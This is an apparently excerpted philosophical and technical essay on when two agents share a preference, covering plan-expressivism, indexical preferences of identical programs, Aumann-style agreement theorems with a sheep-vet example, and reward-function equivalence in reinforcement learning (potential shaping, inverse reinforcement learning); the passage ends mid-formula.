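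A chess player may judge that her opponent should castle while hoping that he doesn't. Her judgment depends on his aims and reveals little about hers. Decisions for C can therefore test a judge's preference only if the judge bases them on its own aims, as Nesov's human and paperclip maximizer did when each said what the other should make. This sense of "should" is narrower than the everyday one that Ayars set out to explain.

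Decisions also have to be compatible. If the friend tells the diner to get the last burrito and then orders it herself, he can fairly complain. Ayars concludes that it is irrational to decide on actions for two people that they can't both carry out. The Subtle View has no such rule. The friend can plan to order the last burrito if she is the diner, and also order it as herself, because she is never both people.

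Ayars uses this rule against rational egoism, the doctrine that everyone should do what is best for himself. When two people compete for the same object, the egoist has to judge that each of them should take it, which is incoherent if judgments are decisions. The egoist can instead claim that everyone should *try* to do what is best for himself, since two people can both try to get the same thing. Ayars says the same about a burglar who judges that the homeowner should call the police and that he himself should cut the phone lines. The burglar ought to say that she should try to call and that he should try to stop her.

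### Bob's great-aunt and Claire's uncle

Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, gives a case in which two incompatible judgments both seem right. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt at her nursing home this weekend, but he is selfish and has booked a luxury getaway. The first judgment is that Bob should visit, and the second is that his sister should, because he won't. The home allows only one visitor per weekend, so on Ayars's view anyone who makes both judgments is incoherent.

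Shea argues that once it is certain that Bob isn't coming, his sister simply should visit, and Bob still should too, because being sure to break his promise doesn't release him from it. So the conflict remains even if one replies that she should visit *if Bob doesn't*, which is compatible with a visit from Bob. Saying that both of them should try wouldn't help much either. The sister should visit because Bob isn't trying, and she would have no reason to go if he did.

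Gibbard has no difficulty with this case. A judge can plan to visit if she is Bob and plan to visit if she is his sister, because she will never be in both situations at once. Shea's other main case is a problem for Gibbard as well as for Ayars. Claire's uncle is in hospital. The best thing she could do is drive there and visit him, and the next best is to stay at home and phone him. She is able to visit him, but whenever she drives to the hospital she goes for a massage at the spa next door instead.

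*Possibilists* hold that people should take the best course of action open to them, so Claire should drive to the hospital and visit. *Actualists* hold that people should do something if doing it is better than what would happen if they didn't. On this view, Claire should visit, because a visit is better than no visit. But she should also stay at home and phone, because otherwise she would end up at the spa and her uncle would hear from nobody.

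The actualist's two judgments are both about Claire in the same world. If h(w, Claire) permits only driving to the hospital, it can't also permit only phoning from home, so no hyperplan fits both judgments. Decisions for Claire conflict in the same way. Both theories therefore make actualism incoherent. Shea objects that a theory of what normative judgments are should not depend on a controversial view about what people should do.

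Shea suggests fixing this by making each plan relative to a set of options. The third-agent criterion needs the same fix. Suppose Claire has two cousins, an actualist and a possibilist. For their uncle, both would like a visit best, a phone call next and silence least, and both expect Claire to end up at the spa. But the actualist says that Claire should stay at home and phone, and the possibilist denies it, so by the criterion they have different preferences. The difference disappears if the question specifies the options. Both cousins would have Claire visit if she can choose between visiting, phoning and the spa, and phone if she can choose only between phoning and the spa. P therefore has to take the options as an input, along with the judge and the third agent.

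Shea also distinguishes what each of two people should do from what they should do jointly. Bob should visit and so should his sister, but it is false that they should visit together. A judge can plan for being Bob or for being his sister, but nobody can be both, so it is unclear what plan a judgment about the pair could be. A test that asks about one C at a time can still detect preferences about pairs by asking about a C who controls what both people do, such as a nurse who decides which visitors to let in.

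### Two egoists

An *indexical preference*, which philosophers also call *de se*, is one that refers to its own holder, such as wanting that *I* have the cake. For these preferences, the two readings of the criterion give different answers about who shares a preference with whom.

To see how, write v_A(x, i) for the utility that A's preference assigns to outcome x when "I" refers to agent i. As before, C supplies the probabilities. If A's prescription is a plan for being C, it is

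the action a that maximizes Σ p_C(x | a) · v_A(x, C).

If it is a decision for C, it is

the action a that maximizes Σ p_C(x | a) · v_A(x, A).

The formulas differ only in whom "I" refers to. The warden's preference for a standing barn isn't about him, so v_warden(x, i) is the same for every i and both formulas give the same action.

Take two egoists, Dora and Emil, who each want all the flour in the village for themselves. For both of them, v(x, i) is the number of sacks that i ends up with. C is a clerk with ten sacks of flour. If Dora is the clerk, keeping the flour is worth 10 to her and giving it away is worth 0, so she plans to keep it. If she instead decides for the clerk, she counts only the sacks that go to Dora. For comparison, the village priest wants the flour to go to the hungriest family.

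| Judge | Plan for being the clerk | Decision for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | keep the flour | give it to Dora |
| Emil | keep the flour | give it to Emil |
| Priest | give it to the hungriest family | give it to the hungriest family |

Dora and Emil make the same plan for being any given person, so they share a preference on the Subtle View's reading of the criterion. They don't share one on the reading that uses decisions, because they disagree about the clerk and about Dora herself. Emil would have Dora hand over her flour.

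Ayars uses a similar character against Gibbard. An egomaniac thinks everyone should do what is best for *her*. She plans to do what is best for Mary if she is Mary, because that would then be best for her. But she doesn't think Mary should do what is best for Mary, because she knows she isn't Mary. The Subtle View treats planning what to do if she is Mary and judging what Mary should do as the same judgment. Ayars admits that the example isn't conclusive. It also seems possible to judge that the evening star is rising without judging that the morning star is, even though they are the same planet, and some philosophers deny that these are different judgments.

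The egomaniac is a problem for the criterion too. She and a sincere rational egoist, who thinks that everyone should look after himself, both plan to keep the flour in the case where they are the clerk. But the rational egoist thinks the clerk should keep it, while the egomaniac wants the clerk to give it to her. If the criterion compares only plans for being C, it doesn't distinguish them.

Gibbard's framework does allow for someone who wants the flour to go to Dora in particular. According to Ayars, Gibbard lets a person plan differently for being Jane and for being Mary, even if their situations are otherwise exactly alike. A hyperplan could therefore require everyone except Dora to give her their flour. Anyone with this hyperplan would keep giving Dora flour even if they woke up as the clerk. This preference refers to Dora by name and isn't indexical, so both readings treat it alike.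 It may be hard to find out whether Dora's own preference is of this kind or an ordinary selfish one, because she never wakes up as the clerk.

### Identical programs

The same question is clearer for computer programs, because two of them can be exact copies. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, imagines two copies of an agent that seeks resources, in a shared environment. He says that an agent optimizes a utility function if it pushes its environment towards states to which the function assigns higher values. Each copy pushes the world towards a state in which it has the resources itself, so the two optimize different utility functions even though their code is the same.

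Robert Miles, in a comment on Skalse's post, traced this to words like "me" in the source code. Until somebody specifies which agent "me" refers to, the code doesn't define a function from states of the world to numbers. In the notation used for Dora and Emil, the code contains v(x, i), and each copy gets its own utility function by putting itself in the place of i:

u₁(x) = v(x, 1) and u₂(x) = v(x, 2).

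Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of two clones who fight over dollars because each wants them in his own wallet. Vaniver wasn't sure how far the argument extends beyond such cases. Chris van Merwijk thought it extends to almost all agents, because two identical agents in different places have different surroundings, even if their code never mentions "me".

People have also argued online about whether two copies of this kind are steering the future in the same direction. One side says that in a reasonable sense they are, because they run identical algorithms, even if each is trying to monopolize all the planet's resources and one copy's gain is the other's loss. The other side says that a direction for the world should depend only on what the world is like, not on which agent is steering. On that view, a program that makes paperclips on one owner's machine and staples on another's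 would be a function that returns a direction once someone specifies the machine, with no direction of its own.

An agent's preference can depend on who it is even if it wants nothing for itself. Suppose two AIs run the same program, which aims for paperclips if the AI running it can blow up the Earth and for staples if it can't. If one AI controls the world's nuclear weapons and the other controls only the stock markets, the first will aim for paperclips and the second for staples.

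The two sides of this argument are talking about different relations. The copies have the same v, which we see when we compare their plans for being C, but they have different utility functions, u₁ and u₂, which we see when we compare their decisions for C. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to give a machine a human's preference. A robot with an exact copy of a selfish owner's v would want all the flour for itself, so its designer would first have to replace "me" with the owner.

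A commenter called cousin_it suggested that very intelligent copies would never come into conflict. Before making any observations, a copy doesn't know which one it is. It could therefore rewrite itself to maximize a weighted sum,

U(x) = Σ pᵢ · v(x, i),

where pᵢ is the probability, as it sees things at the start, that it is copy i. Suppose there are two copies with a probability of 1/2 each, and 100 sacks of flour. If they fight, 40 sacks burn and each copy gets 30, so U is 30. If they don't fight, U is 50 however they divide the flour. U no longer depends on which copy calculates it, so after the rewrite the copies share a preference on both readings.

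Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate when enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than fighting, so one could argue in the same way that no two very intelligent agents are likely to have different utility functions. Van Merwijk added that an agent might not know about its copies, or might be unable to change its code before it had made observations. cousin_it agreed that the suggestion was mostly about idealized agents. Even for idealized agents, the need to rewrite their code suggests that the copies' original aims conflicted.

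### Compatible aims

Dora and Emil can have the same indexical preference and still be enemies, while people with entirely different preferences can get on well. If an organist cares only about getting the church organ tuned and a rice farmer cares only about flooding the meadow, both can have what they want.

Aims are compatible when at least one achievable outcome is best for everyone concerned. Compatibility is not an equivalence relation. The organist's aims are compatible with the rice farmer's and with those of a shepherd who wants to keep the meadow dry, but the farmer's and shepherd's aims conflict. Sharing a preference therefore can't mean having compatible aims, or the organist would share a preference with two people who want opposite things.

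Two agents are guaranteed to have compatible aims if they rank all outcomes the same way once each has replaced "I" with itself. Whatever is best for one is then best for the other. They can still interfere with each other if their beliefs differ, as the two paperclip maximizers did over the iron ore.

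## Making the same decision from the same information

The two paperclip maximizers would dig in the same place if they had the same information about the ore and drew the same conclusions from it. Economists call agents *like-minded* when they would make the same decision given the same information. They have proved theorems about like-mindedness, which is close to the third-agent criterion. The best known is that like-minded agents can't keep deciding differently once their decisions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's decision, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The original proof relies on what agents would do with information they could never have. The third-agent criterion also relies on states that the judge never occupies, so it might have the same fault.

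### Partitions and decision functions

Suppose a ewe has one of four equally likely diseases, numbered 1 to 4. Two vets, Ines and Jakob, must each recommend either a drug or waiting. The drug cures diseases 1 and 4 but harms a ewe with disease 2 or 3. Ines takes the ewe's temperature, which is high with diseases 1 and 2 and normal with 3 and 4. Jakob examines her hooves, which have blisters only with disease 4. The vets don't tell each other what they find.

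In this kind of model, an agent's information is the set of states it can't rule out. Ines's information is {1, 2} if the ewe has a fever and {3, 4} if not. Jakob's is {4} if he sees blisters and {1, 2, 3} if he doesn't. Each vet's sets form a *partition* of the four states, which means they don't overlap and together cover every state. The sets in a partition are called its *cells*.

A *decision function* D maps each set of states to the action an agent with that information would take. Suppose both vets assign a utility of 6 to giving the drug when it works, −4 to giving it when it does harm, and 0 to waiting. If the drug works with probability p, giving it has an expected utility of 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, so the vets favour giving it when p is above 40%.

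| Information | Chance that the drug works | Expected utility of the drug | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1 | drug |
| {3, 4} | 1/2 | 1 | drug |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | −2/3 | wait |
| {4} | 1 | 6 | drug |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/2 | 1 | drug |

Two agents are like-minded if D_A(E) = D_B(E) for every set of states E. Ines and Jakob are like-minded because they have the same utilities and started with the same probabilities. If the ewe has disease 1, they still make different decisions, because Ines's information is {1, 2} and Jakob's is {1, 2, 3}.

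If all that matters about a third agent C is the set E of states that C can't rule out, then P(A, C) is D_A(E), and agreeing about every C is the same as being like-minded. But a decision function also depends on the agent's own starting probabilities. Two vets can therefore share a preference without being like-minded, as Ann and Ben do with the umbrella.

Like-minded agents can also have different preferences. A vet who puts the drug's harm at −5 instead of −4 would give it only if the chance that it helps were above 5/11, or about 45%. With four equally likely diseases, that chance is 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1, so this vet makes the same decision as Ines for all 15 nonempty sets of diseases. They would decide differently only if the chance were between 40% and 45%. A decision function gives the agent's own action, so the egoists Dora and Emil are also like-minded if we call the action "keep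 the flour".

### The agreement theorem

An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities are equal.

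Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended this result from probabilities to decisions. As Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, state the theorem, two people with partitions of the kind Ines and Jakob have must take the same action if

1. they follow the same decision function,
2. the function satisfies the sure-thing principle, and
3. the action each of them plans to take is common knowledge.

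Bonanno and Nehring illustrate the theorem with a story that Aumann attributed to Bacharach. Two detectives from the same police school investigate a murder separately. The night before they have to name a suspect, they tell each other whom they plan to arrest but don't share their clues. According to the theorem, they will arrest the same person.

The *sure-thing principle* comes from Leonard Savage. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the coming presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing the outcome. For a decision function D, the principle requires that if D gives the same action for each of several sets that don't overlap, it also gives that action for their union.

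Agents who maximize expected utility satisfy the principle when the sets don't overlap, because the expected utility of an action over the union is then a weighted average of its expected utilities over the parts. For the vets, the drug has an expected utility of 1 on both {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so it also has an expected utility of 1 on all four states. If the sets overlap, the principle can fail. The drug is the right choice on {1, 2} and on {1, 3}, where its chance of working is 1/2, but the wrong one on {1, 2, 3}, where its chance is only 1/3. Disease 1 helps justify the drug in both smaller sets but counts only once in their union.

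Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than knowing what the other person will do. Suppose the ewe has disease 1. Ines sees the fever, infers that there are no blisters and so knows that Jakob will wait. Jakob knows that Ines will choose the drug, because she would do so with or without a fever. Both know both decisions, and the decisions differ. But Jakob can't rule out disease 3. If the ewe had disease 3, Ines couldn't rule out disease 4, so she wouldn't know what Jakob would do. Jakob therefore doesn't know that Ines knows his decision.

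To see how the proof works, suppose that the ewe has disease 1 and that it *is* common knowledge that Ines will choose the drug and Jakob will wait. Ines can't rule out disease 2, Jakob can't rule out disease 3, and with disease 3 Ines couldn't rule out disease 4. Common knowledge requires each agent's choice to be the same in every state this chain reaches, so Ines must choose the drug and Jakob must wait in all four.

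Ines then chooses the drug on both her cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so by the sure-thing principle, D({1, 2, 3, 4}) = drug. Jakob waits on both his cells, {1, 2, 3} and {4}, so by the same principle, D({1, 2, 3, 4}) = wait. The vets have the same decision function, and it can't give two actions for one set, so the supposition was false. In the table, it fails because Jakob would choose the drug if he saw blisters. The general proof follows the same steps, because the states that such chains reach always make up whole cells of both partitions.

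If the vets start talking, they soon agree. Jakob says he would wait, which tells Ines that the ewe doesn't have disease 4. She still can't tell disease 1 from disease 2, so she says she would still choose the drug. If the ewe had disease 3, Ines would now know it and would wait, so Jakob can rule out disease 3. That leaves him with {1, 2}, and he too chooses the drug.

Two people can agree and still be wrong. If the ewe has disease 2, the conversation goes the same way, and Ines talks Jakob out of a correct decision. In a longer example in Bonanno and Nehring's survey, two scientists start out 75% confident in a false proposition, run separate experiments, exchange their probabilities until they agree, and end up 78% confident in it.

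### Information that no agent could have

In *Agreeing to disagree after all* (1990), Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected to the last step of the proof, which uses D({1, 2, 3, 4}), the decision of somebody who knows neither the ewe's temperature nor the state of her hooves. Ines always knows the temperature and Jakob always knows the state of the hooves, so neither could ever be in that position.

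Tarbush (2016), in *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results*, reproduces their two main arguments. The sure-thing principle requires decisions for unions of an agent's cells, but because cells don't overlap, a union of two or more can never be the agent's information. Like-mindedness requires an agent to have decisions for other agents' cells. Ines, for example, would need a decision for {1, 2, 3}, but her information is always {1, 2} or {3, 4}.

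Leaving the thermometer at home wouldn't solve the problem, because Ines would then know that she hadn't taken the temperature, whereas in all four states of the model she has taken it. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, explains why the problem is general. In a partition model, an agent that doesn't know a fact knows that it doesn't know it. If Ines knows in one state that the ewe has a fever and doesn't know it in another, then in the second state she knows that she doesn't know of any fever, which she doesn't know in the first. Therefore an agent can't simply know less in one state than in another. It either knows the same things in both or knows something in each that it doesn't know in the other.

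Bonanno and Nehring also give Moses and Nachum's example of three murder suspects, A, B and C. Detectives who know the culprit indict that person. If they have cleared exactly one suspect, they arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and if they have cleared nobody, they arrest nobody. This rule seems to satisfy the sure-thing principle, since it never gives the same action for two sets of suspects that don't overlap. Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, so he plans to arrest nobody. When Columbo tells him his plan, Maigret learns that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but he still can't rule out any suspect. They can therefore keep different plans even when both plans are common knowledge.

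The theorem still holds here, because a full description of a state must also include what each detective has found. "Columbo has cleared C" and "Columbo has cleared B" then describe sets of states that don't overlap, even though A could be guilty in both. Columbo would arrest A in either case, so the sure-thing principle requires Maigret to arrest A once he knows that one of these statements is true. Under the rule he arrests nobody, so the rule violates the principle.

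Maigret is in fact ignoring evidence. Suppose all three suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and Columbo's investigation was equally likely to clear either of the two innocent ones. If A is guilty, Columbo is certain to clear B or C and to plan A's arrest. If B or C is guilty, the chance that he plans to arrest A is only 1/2. Once Maigret hears the plan, his probability for A's guilt should rise from 1/3 to

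1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2,

which is the probability Columbo gives it.

### Whether the criterion has the same fault

Under the third-agent criterion, the judge considers what C should do with C's information, so C must be able to have that information, but the judge need not. Ines can judge that Jakob should wait when he has seen healthy hooves and no thermometer, even though she could never be in that position herself. The problem comes back only if saying what Jakob should do means saying what Ines would do with his information. Nesov's reply to the collapse argument already gave a reason to reject that reading.

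The criterion must exclude impossible third agents. For example, C can't have read the thermometer, remember the result, and still consider all four diseases possible. It would make no sense to say that two judges have different preferences because they would advise such a C differently. But an apprentice who hasn't examined the ewe is a possible C, and the apprentice's information about her disease is exactly {1, 2, 3, 4}.

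Tarbush keeps the agents in their own places and adds states to the model. For each vet, he duplicates every state, and in the duplicates that vet can't tell the two cells apart. This adds eight states here. In Ines's duplicates, she can't rule out any disease. Jakob's information is the same as before, and both vets still believe that Ines knows whether the ewe has a fever, because neither ever considers the duplicates possible. Ines is like someone who is sure she took the temperature but can't say what it was. She now has the union {1, 2, 3, 4} as her information in some state of the model, so the proof no longer needs a decision for an impossible situation.

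In an earlier version, *Agreeing on decisions* (2013), Tarbush described such an agent as imagining herself to be more ignorant, but in the later paper he says that she *is* more ignorant. A woman who takes an umbrella for shade in strong sun and for shelter in heavy rain should also take one when she doesn't know which to expect. It is less obvious that she should take one when she only imagines not knowing.

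Tarbush also weakens like-mindedness, requiring two agents to agree only about information that both could have. He considers it an advantage that nobody has to make decisions for other people's cells. But this makes his version of like-mindedness a poor test of shared preference. With the duplicates added, the only information that both Ines and Jakob could have is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Suppose Ines put the drug's harm at −2 instead of −4, so that she would give it whenever its chance was above 25%. She would tell Jakob to give it to a ewe with healthy hooves, and he would refuse. They would still be like-minded in Tarbush's sense, because both would give the drug to a ewe that nobody had examined. The third-agent criterion detects the difference because it includes Ines's decisions for Jakob's cells.

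Moses and Nachum's own repair maps each set of states to the information in it that is relevant to the decision, though Tarbush remarks that it isn't always obvious how to find such a map. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, also offer a version of the theorem without the flaw. Tarbush says they assume that decisions depend only on what agents know about basic facts, such as whether it is raining, and not on what they know about each other's knowledge. He objects that a client may want to pay an analyst for advice only if the client knows the analyst is better informed. The third-agent criterion can allow for such cases, because C's epistemic state includes what C knows about other people.

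### Following someone who knows more

Samet avoids comparing one agent's knowledge in different states and instead compares the knowledge of two agents in the same state. Agent j is *at least as knowledgeable* as agent i if j knows every event that i knows. Samet's *interpersonal sure-thing principle* then requires that

if i knows that j is at least as knowledgeable as i, and i knows that j's decision is d, then i's decision is also d.

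Samet adapts the detective story to explain it. Alice and Bob, who trained at the same police academy, collect evidence together until Bob goes home at five. Alice works on into the night. Bob knows that she has all his evidence and more, and that she uses the same methods. If he also knows whom she has decided to arrest, he can infer that he would have made the same decision with her evidence, so he should make it now.

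Under this principle, agents who know the same things must decide alike, so it implies a form of like-mindedness. But it doesn't constrain Ines and Jakob, because neither ever knows that the other is at least as knowledgeable. Samet therefore adds a condition. If a new agent joins the group and never knows anything that the others don't, it must be possible to give this agent decisions that also satisfy the principle. He calls such an agent an *epistemic dummy*. In his story, it is a detective named E. P. Dummy, whose only source of information is his television.

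The vets' apprentice, Karl, can play this part. He hasn't examined the ewe, and he knows that both vets know at least as much as he does. If it were common knowledge that Ines would choose the drug and Jakob would wait, Karl would know it too. The principle would then require him to choose the drug because Ines does and to wait because Jakob does. He can't do both, so if the vets' decisions are common knowledge, they must be the same. The proof is the same as before, except that {1, 2, 3, 4} is now an actual third agent's information.

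Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, gives a condition that doesn't require a Karl. If Ines would choose the drug whether or not the ewe had a fever, the fever is irrelevant, and her decision must depend only on what she would know in both cases. The same is true of Jakob if he would decide the same way with or without blisters. If the two vets have the same information once irrelevant facts are removed, they should make the same decision. Samet proves that this condition holds exactly when agents can't agree to disagree. His earlier condition is stronger than the result requires.

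He also explicitly requires the agents to have the same interests, as two doctors do when both want what is best for their patient. Otherwise one agent's decision would be no guide to what the other should do. A human who knows that a paperclip maximizer is better informed still has no reason to copy its decision about the steel wire. The principle can't be used to find out whether two agents share a preference, since it applies only to agents who do. But it gives a good answer to the worry about ignorance when the judge shares C's preference and knows what C has decided. A poorly informed judge should then prescribe the better-informed C's decision, not what looks best on the judge's own evidence.

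Karl can reason this way because he has the same list of diseases as the vets. He doesn't know which disease the ewe has, but he knows what it would mean to find out, and he can work out what he would do with Ines's information. Suppose the ewe's owner has never heard of these diseases and believes that ewes fall ill when somebody bewitches them, so his only states are "bewitched" and "not bewitched".

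The owner is sure that this ewe is bewitched. He thinks Ines is missing the most important fact about the animal, one that a thermometer can't reveal, so he doesn't regard her as at least as knowledgeable as he is. Samet's definition compares what two agents know about events, which are subsets of a single set of states that both agents use, but the owner and Ines use different sets of states. He also can't work out what he would do with her information, because his decision function has no value for {1, 2}.

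We could instead treat the owner as someone who can't tell the four diseases apart, and give him the same information as Karl. In a partition model he would then know that he doesn't know whether the ewe has disease 1, but he can't know this if he has never heard of disease 1. Samet's later results avoid this difficulty because they also hold in models where agents may be ignorant of their own ignorance. But in these models everybody's knowledge still concerns the same set of states, unlike in the models economists use for agents who are unaware of some distinctions.

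The model would also have to assume that the owner and Ines have the same interests. Karl judges the drug by its effect on each of the four diseases, as the vets do. The owner wants the ewe free of witchcraft, and it isn't clear whether this is Ines's aim described in different words.

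## Recommending the same behaviour in every environment

Each vet makes one decision, but most aims take many steps, and the best first step depends on what will be possible later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards, usually represents a preference in such problems as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every step the agent might take. Researchers have worked out when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and their results can be read as exact versions of the third-agent criterion.

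The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A,
- a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s,
- a starting state,
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), and
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

The *environment* is everything except the reward function. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value.

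Suppose a carter is at home with a load of grain. There are three states: home, mill and town. Each day at home he can stay, drive to the mill or drive straight to town. From the mill he can only go on to town, where he remains and earns no further rewards. The discount rate is 0.9. Lotte, Milan and Nora each have a view about what he should do.

| | Lotte | Milan | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a day at home | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
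| Reward for home to mill | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Reward for mill to town | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward for home to town | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| **Value of going by the mill** | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| **Value of going straight to town** | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| **Value of staying at home for good** | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Lotte assigns a value of 10 to flour sold in town and 5 to unground grain. The flour is sold a day later, so she values going by the mill at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and would send the carter that way.

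The carter is the third agent, C, and his situation is C's environment, which determines what he can do and how his actions are likely to turn out. The judge's reward function determines what the results are worth. P(A, C) is the set of policies that are optimal for A's reward function in C's environment.

### Potential shaping

Milan's rewards look very different from Lotte's. He gives 7 as soon as the carter reaches the mill, nothing for the sale of the flour, and a small penalty for each day at home. But he ranks the three policies in the same order as Lotte, and each of his values is 2 below hers.

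Milan's rewards come from Lotte's by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 2 at home, 10 at the mill and 0 in town. The drive to the mill gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, the drive from the mill to town gets 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and a day at home gets 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2.

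Along any path, all but one of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so every policy's total reward falls by the potential of the starting state, which is 2 here. A carter who never leaves home loses 0.2 at each step, which after discounting also totals 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. The cancellation doesn't depend on which roads exist or how safe they are, so potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies in every environment with the same discount rate.

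Programmers use shaping to give a learning system extra rewards before it reaches its goal. Bonuses that don't come from a potential can change which behaviour is best. If Lotte added 2 for every day at home, staying there for good would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and the carter would never leave. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses of this kind. They also proved that, apart from potential-based shaping and positive linear transformations, no change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the decision process.

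Adding the same constant c to every reward is potential shaping in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). The transformation u′ = au + b is therefore still allowed, but so are many other changes.

### Agreement about one environment

Nora agrees with Lotte about flour but dislikes the sale of unground grain. Both would send the carter to the mill, so they have the same optimal policy. But if a flood closed the road to the mill, Lotte would send him straight to town and Nora would keep him at home. Having the same optimal policies is therefore a weaker relation than ranking all policies alike.

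Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly when two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies in a given environment. There must be a function ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the next state, which may be a matter of chance, and ψ(s) is the most that R₂ allows an agent to earn from s onwards. For Nora, ψ is 9 at home, 10 at the mill and 0 in town. Driving to the mill gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is an equality. Staying another day gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and going straight to town gives −1, both of which are below 9. She could replace the −1 by any number less than 9 and still give this carter the same advice as Lotte.

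Preserving the whole ranking of policies leaves a judge much less freedom to change the reward function. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and *S′-redistribution*, which is any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. Suppose the road is icy, and a carter who sets out for the mill gets there half the time and otherwise ends up back at home. A judge could add 1 to the reward for a trip that reaches the mill and subtract 1 from the reward for a trip that ends back at home without changing any policy's value.

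S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible step. No road leads from the town back to the mill, so Lotte could value that journey at a million without changing her advice to this carter. If somebody built the road, she would want him to drive back and forth indefinitely.

### Agreement about other environments

Even a slight change in the environment can turn complete agreement into complete disagreement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that can step up, down, left or right on a slippery grid. A step to the right lands with equal probability on the square to the right, the one above that square or the one below it, and the other directions work the same way.

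One judge gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right, −1 for landing anywhere to the left, and 0 for landing straight above or below. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. A step to the right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average to the second judge, the same as to the first. Both judges also value steps to the left at −1 and steps up or down at 0, so they rank all policies alike. But if the walker stops slipping, the first judge will prefer steps to the right and the second will prefer steps to the left.

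Even if the boots slipped only once in a hundred steps, the second judge could have the same effect by giving 199 instead of 2 for the diagonals, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the transition probabilities of two environments differ at all, judges who rank all policies alike in one can disagree as much as possible in the other. This particular failure can't happen if rewards depend only on the state and the action, because S′-redistribution requires rewards that vary with where a step ends.

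The discount rate can cause the same trouble. For an impatient carter with a discount rate of 0.4, going by the mill is now worth only 4 by Lotte's rewards and going straight to town is worth 5, while the values by Milan's rewards are 7 and 3. The two sets of rewards therefore recommend different routes to this carter, even though they recommend the same behaviour in every environment with a discount rate of 0.9. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state environment to explain why even a small change in the discount rate can do this.

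Whether Lotte and Milan share a preference therefore depends on whose impatience counts. They will always agree if they judge every carter by their own discount rate of 0.9, but they won't always agree if they use each carter's own rate. This is a small instance of whpearson's question about which parts of a mind belong to its epistemic state, since impatience could be a fact about C's situation or part of what the judge wants.

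Even if everyone has the same discount rate, agreement about every environment doesn't quite guarantee the same preference. Skalse and Abate give a counterexample, which one can turn into a story about a dice game at an inn. After each game, the guest either stays at the inn or goes home. Olga gives 1 if the guest stays and 1/2 if the guest goes home, Piet gives 1/2 and 1, and neither cares about anything else. If the guest stays with probability q, the expected reward for a game is

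(1 + q)/2 for Olga and 1 − q/2 for Piet.

Both are positive for every q, so in every environment Olga and Piet want the guest to play as often as possible, with earlier games counting for more, and they rank all policies alike. But Olga would rather games end with the guest at the inn than at home, while Piet has the opposite preference.

No guest can reveal this difference, because a guest chooses only whether to play. The landlord could reveal it if he set the odds, because he would then be choosing between environments. Skalse and Abate prove that if two judges agree about all choices of this wider kind, meaning choices between any probability distributions over complete histories with the same starting state, then their rewards differ only by potential shaping and a positive factor. The example of Olga and Piet is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns changes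 that have to be safe whatever the original rewards were.

### Choosing the environments

We usually have to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much more an experimenter can learn by choosing the agent's environments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, which real agents rarely do, and that its rewards depend only on its current state. They call two reward functions *behaviorally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies for every possible set of actions, transition probabilities and discount rate.

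Under these assumptions, R and R′ are equivalent exactly when

R′(s) = αR(s) + c for every state s,

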